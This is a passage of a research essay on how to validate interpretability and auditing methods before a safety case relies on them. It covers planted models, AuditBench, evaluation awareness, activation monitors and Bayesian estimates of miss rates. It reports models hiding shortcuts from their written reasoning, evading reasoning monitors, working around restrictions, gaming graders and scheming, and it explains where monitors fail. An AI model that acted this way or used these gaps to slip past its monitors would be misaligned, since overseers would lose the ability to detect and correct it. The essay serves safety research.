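Natural cases avoid the artefacts of planting, but researchers rarely know the correct answer for them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses planted models because the truth about natural misbehaviour is often unknown and other explanations are hard to rule out. A natural case can still be useful if researchers know part of the answer.

Developers might sometimes know the cause of a behaviour they didn't plant. For example, a developer might discover that it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues note that rewards based on written reasoning can teach a model to obscure its reasoning. The model might then take as many shortcuts as before but mention fewer of them.

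Researchers know the cause here, and they can identify a shortcut from the work itself rather than the model's account of it. They could give an auditor this model and a version trained without the mistake, and ask what had changed. They could also test whether a tool that reads activations can distinguish answers with an unmentioned shortcut from answers without a shortcut. They could not use the case to check an explanation of the mechanism, because they know about the penalty but not whether the model learned to conceal shortcuts or just stopped writing about them.

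In other cases researchers can confirm the behaviour but don't know its cause. Google DeepMind also had its agent compare ordinary Gemini models, and it found a harmless difference. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about both men and women and varied their names. The agent saw only the models' answers, so it could not tell where the habit came from.

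Researchers could check an auditor's report of this habit by sampling more stories, but they have no known answer against which to check an explanation of it. They could still test one indirectly. If a tool traced the habit to a particular internal representation, changing that representation should make the characters more varied without making the stories worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash lacks the habit, so researchers could use it to check for false alarms, though the two models differ in many other ways.

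Tests in which researchers tell a model to misbehave measure its ability to do so, rather than how often it would misbehave by itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, but the evidence came largely from tests that instructed them to do so.

Developers may also have records of actions that nobody intended, such as a model working around a restriction when it should have stopped. They could use these records to test whether a monitor raises an alarm before the model acts, and how often it raises false alarms in similar runs. The records are weaker evidence about motive, because a model that gets around a barrier may have understood that it shouldn't, or may have treated the barrier as a technical fault.

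Natural cases have their own selection problem, because researchers only know about the faults that someone noticed. A tool could find all of these and still miss the faults that leave no sign in behaviour, which a company would most need interpretability to find.

### Better planted models, and their limits

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models with different training methods, data and base models, including distilled ones. This would expose a tool that works only on behaviour planted in one way. It can't guarantee that any of the models resembles one whose behaviour arose by itself. Their own experiments were also limited to harmless habits in models with about a billion parameters.

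Wang and colleagues suggest repairing some of the damage by averaging the planted model's weights with the original's:

$$
W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}.
$$

In one model with a planted age bias, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. Lowering it further, towards the original model, restored more of the medical accuracy and natural reasoning, but at $q = 0.6$ and below the bias became too weak for their purposes. They also advise against mixing in ordinary chat data without another reason to do so, because it made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Both recommendations have evidence behind them, because mixing can remove one artificial mark while adding another.

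Selecting planted models for how natural they look also carries a risk. If researchers discard every model whose activations reveal its training, they make the test harder for tools that read activations, whether or not natural faults leave such traces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are only proxies for realism and that people could over-optimise for them.

Planting a behaviour earlier in training should make it develop alongside the model's other behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues expect this to make it progressively harder to detect, but they tested only one stage, and repeating a developer's training is expensive. The last stage of training may also be the wrong one to imitate. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to the combination of its initial training on text and supervised fine-tuning,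 rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning.

Benchmarks also need models that tool developers never see. Ideally, a separate group would build these models, plant behaviours with methods not used in the public set, and replace the models once the planted behaviours became known.

Researchers can then check whether different sources of truth rank the tools in the same order. For $n$ tools, let $C$ be the number of pairs that two sources rank the same way and $D$ the number they rank in opposite ways. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

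$$
\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.
$$

The rank correlation between two sources' orderings of the tools is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With only four tools, two orderings would agree completely by chance one time in 24, so a useful check needs more tools or more than two sources. Compiled models, several kinds of planted model and the few natural cases would make a better set of sources than planted models alone, because they are less likely to share the same flaw.

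If tools ranked in the same order on planted and natural behaviours, the ranking would help a company choose a tool, but the company still wouldn't know how often that tool succeeds on natural faults. A tool could rank first on both while finding 90% of planted behaviours and 10% of natural ones.

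## What must a validation show before a safety case can rest on it?

A validation must show how often the method finds the problem in models like the one a company wants to deploy, and how often it reports the problem in models that don't have it. Both rates must come from tests that apply the method the way the company will. None of the tests described so far provides all of this, yet developers and evaluators now ask for claims that depend on it.

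### What developers and evaluators ask for

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that took part in this work, said that if models learned to scheme without showing it in their written reasoning, a safety case would need interpretability methods good enough to monitor the reasoning inside the model. Apollo also said that nobody had shown any existing method to be robust enough for that.

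OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before a model is finished. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those about aircraft or nuclear plants.

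*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), reports that the documentation covers training, containment and monitoring. Monitors need high recall on known types of misbehaviour, and training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. A member of another team writes a dissent report after looking for flaws in the argument, and each senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument holds.

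A validation can measure recall more easily for known types of misbehaviour than for a new kind of hidden objective, because a developer can collect examples only of the known types.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (1 October 2026) lists four claims about subversion that developers must be able to make confidently to continue safely. Subversion here means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control.

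1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning.

The fourth claim is about the monitoring rather than the model, and the third depends on it, because a report of no attempts is reassuring only if the company would have seen them. In November, Apollo announced *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining all four areas. The agreement lets Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work.

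Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives reasons to expect less from reading a model's written reasoning, which is the obvious way to support the fourth claim. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, concludes that developers urgently need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring based on activations.

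Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about verifying safety claims is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models to game those benchmarks. Their claims are also too general to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather see outside investigators form hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the conclusions.

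This differs in emphasis from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify developers' stated claims. The fourth claim illustrates Cotra's point. "Subversive reasoning would be detected" can't be verified until someone specifies which reasoning, which monitor and how often the monitor must detect it. Adding a required detection rate would help, but someone would still have to measure the actual rate experimentally.

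### What companies report about their white-box evidence

In a system card, a developer describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, has sections on cover-ups and on evaluation awareness, which is a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic tried to measure this awareness when the model didn't mention it, and also inhibited the model's internal representations of it.

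According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of this work, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder with features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and selected the causally important ones by gradient attribution. *Section 4a*, another summary, reports that white-box methods regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals.

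These findings need different kinds of validation. The finding about concealment could be a false alarm, because a "concealment" feature might also respond to harmless text about secrets. Suppressing the representation and checking whether the behaviour changes is a reasonable test of that finding. The finding that there were no coherent misaligned goals could be a miss, and suppressing representations that the researchers have found can't reveal one they overlooked.

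The figures on evaluation awareness allow a rough check for misses. *Evaluation Awareness*, also a summary of the card, divides the turns in Anthropic's behavioural audits into five groups.

| What the output and the activations suggested | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear reading of the activations | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the output only | 0.8% |
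| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

The model openly showed awareness in 1.1% of turns, and the activation readings clearly agreed in only 0.3%. The readings therefore detected about 27% of the cases in which the answer was known. This estimate is crude because some openly aware turns may belong to the unclear group, the readings may have come from the wrong moment, and unspoken awareness may be easier or harder to detect than spoken awareness. But it is a reason not to treat 83.0% as the share of turns in which the model was unaware.

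The card for Claude Mythos 5 also describes hidden awareness of being graded. Digital Applied (2026) reports that this awareness appeared in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where a model could easily game its grader. The model almost never mentioned it, so only interpretability tools revealed it.

Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low". It rated the risk of its later release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as "low", and attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If the ratings represented probabilities and were based on methods with known miss rates, a reader could work out how much those incidents should have changed them.

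OpenAI uses activations to monitor its models continuously. Classifiers read the activations at every token a model generates and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

In such a sequence, the later stages may never receive a case that the first stage misses. If the classifiers catch 90% of real cases and each of two later stages recognises 90% of those it receives, the system catches $0.9^3$, or about 73%. A validation therefore has to measure the whole sequence as well as its parts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. The recorded incidents are unplanted test cases, which auditing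 benchmarks lack.

### From a test score to a claim about the deployed model

Suppose a company writes in its safety case that an interpretability method found no hidden objective in its model. Let $T$ now mean that the model has a hidden objective. The argument has four steps.

1. The method finds $T$ in test models that have it and seldom reports $T$ in test models that don't.
2. The test models resemble the deployed model in the respects that affect whether the method works.
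3. The company ran the method on the deployed model in the same way as on the test models.
4. Therefore a clean result makes $T$ less likely.

Auditing benchmarks provide a good deal of evidence for the first half of step 1, but very little on false alarms.

Step 2 has the least support, since nobody has shown that planted behaviour resembles behaviour that arises by itself. According to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a scheming model escapes detection in its final form only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave *and* its developers can't understand its reasoning. The difference between planted and natural behaviour would matter most in such a model. A developer could probably have caught a test model that lacks either property anyway.

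As a remedy, Apollo proposes examining versions of the model saved during training, since scheming might be visible halfway through and hidden by the end. These versions could also serve as test models. If one plainly showed scheming, a developer could test whether its method detects it in that version, which comes from the same training run as the model it wants to deploy.

Step 3 should be the easiest to secure. The method includes the prompts, the layers it reads, the alarm threshold, the investigator and the time allowed. Changing any of these can change the detection rate. For example, Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoder for Mythos Preview on a snapshot of the model. If the released weights differed from the snapshot, a validation on one would not automatically apply to the other.

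A company can also break step 3 by how it responds to an alarm. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden objective, and a method that catches 80% of these and raises false alarms on 10% of the others. After one search, 830 models have no alarm, and 20 of them (2.4%) have a hidden objective. Suppose the company then retrains every model with an alarm until the method reports nothing, and this removes 40 of the 80 objectives the method found but only hides the other 40 from it. All 1,000 models now have no alarm, and 60 of them (6%) have a hidden objective.

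The retraining did some good, but the final clean result is uninformative because every model gets one. Apollo has a similar worry about developers who see bad signs in training and add data until the signs disappear, and wants them to record these interventions for outside reviewers. A safety case should likewise include how many times the company searched and what it changed between searches.

### How many behaviours must the method find?

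A perfect score on a few test cases is compatible with a substantial miss rate. If the method misses a share $m$ of behaviours, the probability that it finds $n$ independent ones without a miss is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ at which this probability falls to 5%, so

$$
m_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.
$$

AuditBench has 14 distinct behaviours, and no tool found all of them every time. If one had, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be $1 - 0.05^{1/14}$, or about 19%. With one miss in 14, the bound would be about 30%.

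AuditBench also has 56 models, and it is tempting to put $n = 56$ into the formula, which gives about 5%. This is too optimistic because the 56 models share the same 14 behaviours. A tool that can recognise flattery will tend to recognise it in all four flattering models. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with

$$
n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{56}{1 + (4-1)\rho},
$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results are for models with the same behaviour. If $\rho = 0.5$, the 56 models are worth about 22 independent ones and the bound is roughly 13%. A tool with a perfect score provides no data from which to estimate $\rho$, so 19% is the safer figure.

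Even that bound assumes that the 14 behaviours are a random sample of those the company is worried about. Researchers chose them, and included only those they succeeded in planting. The formula accounts for chance in a small sample, but not for any difficult cases the list leaves out.

### What is a clean result worth?

Call the method's sensitivity $s$, the probability of an alarm when $T$ is true, and its false-alarm rate $f$, the probability of an alarm when $T$ is false. If the company's suspicion before the search was $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives its suspicion after a clean result as

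$$
P(T \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.
$$

The table uses a prior suspicion of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Sensitivity | Suspicion after a clean result | Suspicion after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 40% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the method raises an alarm equally often whether or not the model has a hidden objective, so its results are not evidence either way. A benchmark without clean models can't distinguish this method from a poor but useful one.

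The best AuditBench tool succeeded in 58.0% of attempts. If we treat that as its sensitivity and keep the same assumed false-alarm rate, a clean result would lower the suspicion from 10% to about 4.9%. For conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, so a clean result would lower the suspicion only to about 8.8%. The 4.9% and 8.8% are only illustrative, because AuditBench didn't measure false alarms.

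Doubt about step 2 of the argument weakens the result further. Suppose the company thinks the method is equally likely to keep its 80% sensitivity on the company's own model or to be useless there, with a sensitivity of 10%. The average sensitivity is then 45%, and a clean result leaves a suspicion of 6.4% rather than 2.4%.

A clean result multiplies the odds of $T$ by $(1-s)/(1-f)$, whatever those odds were before. A validation can supply this ratio but not the prior, so the ratio is worth publishing for readers to apply to their own priors. For example, a reader who starts with a 50% suspicion of $T$ will still have an 18% suspicion after a clean result from the method in the top row.

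Evaluations that don't look inside the model need the same validation. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model has the abilities it would need to scheme successfully, and argues that a model without them very likely can't. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes an outside review of such an argument. The reviewers checked its logic and searched for counter-arguments, and they also assessed how strongly the evaluations of stealth and situational awareness supported its conclusion.

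A test can also produce evidence that its result is unreliable. Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less often than its predecessors in Apollo Research's tests, but its outputs also included statements that it was in a test much more often, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. In the terms used here, awareness of the test lowers $s$.

### A checklist

The table adapts five of the criteria for a good within-study comparison to interpretability methods and adds null controls and a black-box baseline. The right-hand column applies the list to AuditBench to assess whether a safety case could rely on its results for white-box tools.

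| Requirement | What it means for a safety case | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Same target | The test models have the problem that the safety case rules out | Partly met. The targets are 14 specific behaviours, and a company may need to rule out a more general aim |
| Blinding | The investigator doesn't know the answer, and nobody tuned the method on the models used for scoring | Partly met. The agent had to discover the behaviour, but the researchers had adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models |
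| Sound benchmark | Separate evidence shows that each test model has the problem | Met for behaviour, since every model showed its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did |
| Competent use | The testers use the method as well as the company will | Doubtful. Several white-box tools read only fixed, generic prompts, and another version of honesty steering did far better |
| Tolerance set beforehand | The company names the detection and false-alarm rates it needs before it sees the results | Missing. A ranking of tools can do without a pass mark, but a safety case can't |
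| Null controls | The testers include matched models without the problem, and the investigator may report nothing | Not met. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent had to make ten predictions |
| Black-box baseline | The same investigator gets the same time without access to the model's internals | Met, with several well-developed black-box tools |

AuditBench was designed to compare auditing tools, and its baselines make it good at that. A company could cite it when choosing a tool, but would need other evidence to show that a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden objective by a particular amount.

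The tolerance is worth working out in advance because it determines how large the test has to be. Suppose the company's suspicion starts at 10%, a clean result has to bring it below 1%, and the method has a false-alarm rate of 10%. By the formula, the method then needs a sensitivity of about 92%, which means a miss rate of no more than 8%. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to find 36 distinct behaviours without a miss. If the suspicion only has to fall to 3%, a sensitivity of 75% is enough, and 11 behaviours without a miss can establish it with the same confidence.

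Nobody has agreed on such figures. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what it would take to pass.

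### Do imperfect methods still add something?

No interpretability method is likely to pass the whole checklist soon, and researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime.

Those who favour using imperfect methods now argue on practical grounds that a developer has to decide about a model with whatever evidence is available, and that the alternatives are getting weaker. Lindsey makes this case for monitoring activations. Apollo Research similarly thinks outside evaluators need white-box access, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had, by December 2025, given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure progress empirically. On this view, a method doesn't need to explain a model completely, or even be right most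 of the time, as long as it improves a decision.

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI tend to call a system safe because the developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. In aerospace, engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms what its writers had already decided. They see the same worry in Ryan Greenblatt's argument that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Developers could easily support such a safety case with a clean result from a method whose miss rate is unknown.

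Part of this disagreement is about whether the methods fail independently. Suppose a behavioural test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% finds nothing, so the suspicion is 2.4%. The company then uses a white-box method with the same false-alarm rate, which also finds nothing. This second result adds more if the white-box method would catch more of the hidden objectives *that the behavioural test misses*. The table assumes that the two methods' false alarms are independent.

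| Share of the remaining hidden objectives that the white-box method catches | Suspicion after both clean results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 0.8% |

A white-box method with an overall sensitivity of 40% could belong in any of these rows. If everything it catches is also obvious from the model's behaviour, it belongs in the top row, and a negative result adds no reassurance. A negative result even raises suspicion slightly, because a model without a hidden objective would sometimes have set off a false alarm. A method with low overall sensitivity could still be valuable if it caught what behavioural tests miss.

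White-box and behavioural tests may or may not fail on the same models. White-box methods use different data, so a model that controls its answers may not control its activations. But a model capable enough to hide its aims from behavioural tests may also reason in ways that its developers can't interpret, in which case both kinds of test would fail. Measuring how often they fail on the same models requires test models that have already passed a thorough black-box audit. The closest figures come from AuditBench's hardest group, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. That is discouraging, but several of the white-box tools couldn't be used on the agent's own conversations, and a tool can help with different models than chat does without raising the average.

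The dispute is easier to settle for alarms than for clean results. With a sensitivity of 40%, an alarm raises the suspicion from 10% to 31%, and investigators can follow it up by reading the transcript, looking for the behaviour in new samples or changing the suspected representation. If the alarm was false, they lose some time. A clean result gives them nothing to follow up, so its value depends entirely on rates measured beforehand. A company can reasonably use a poorly validated method to decide where to look, but should give its clean results little or no weight in the safety case.
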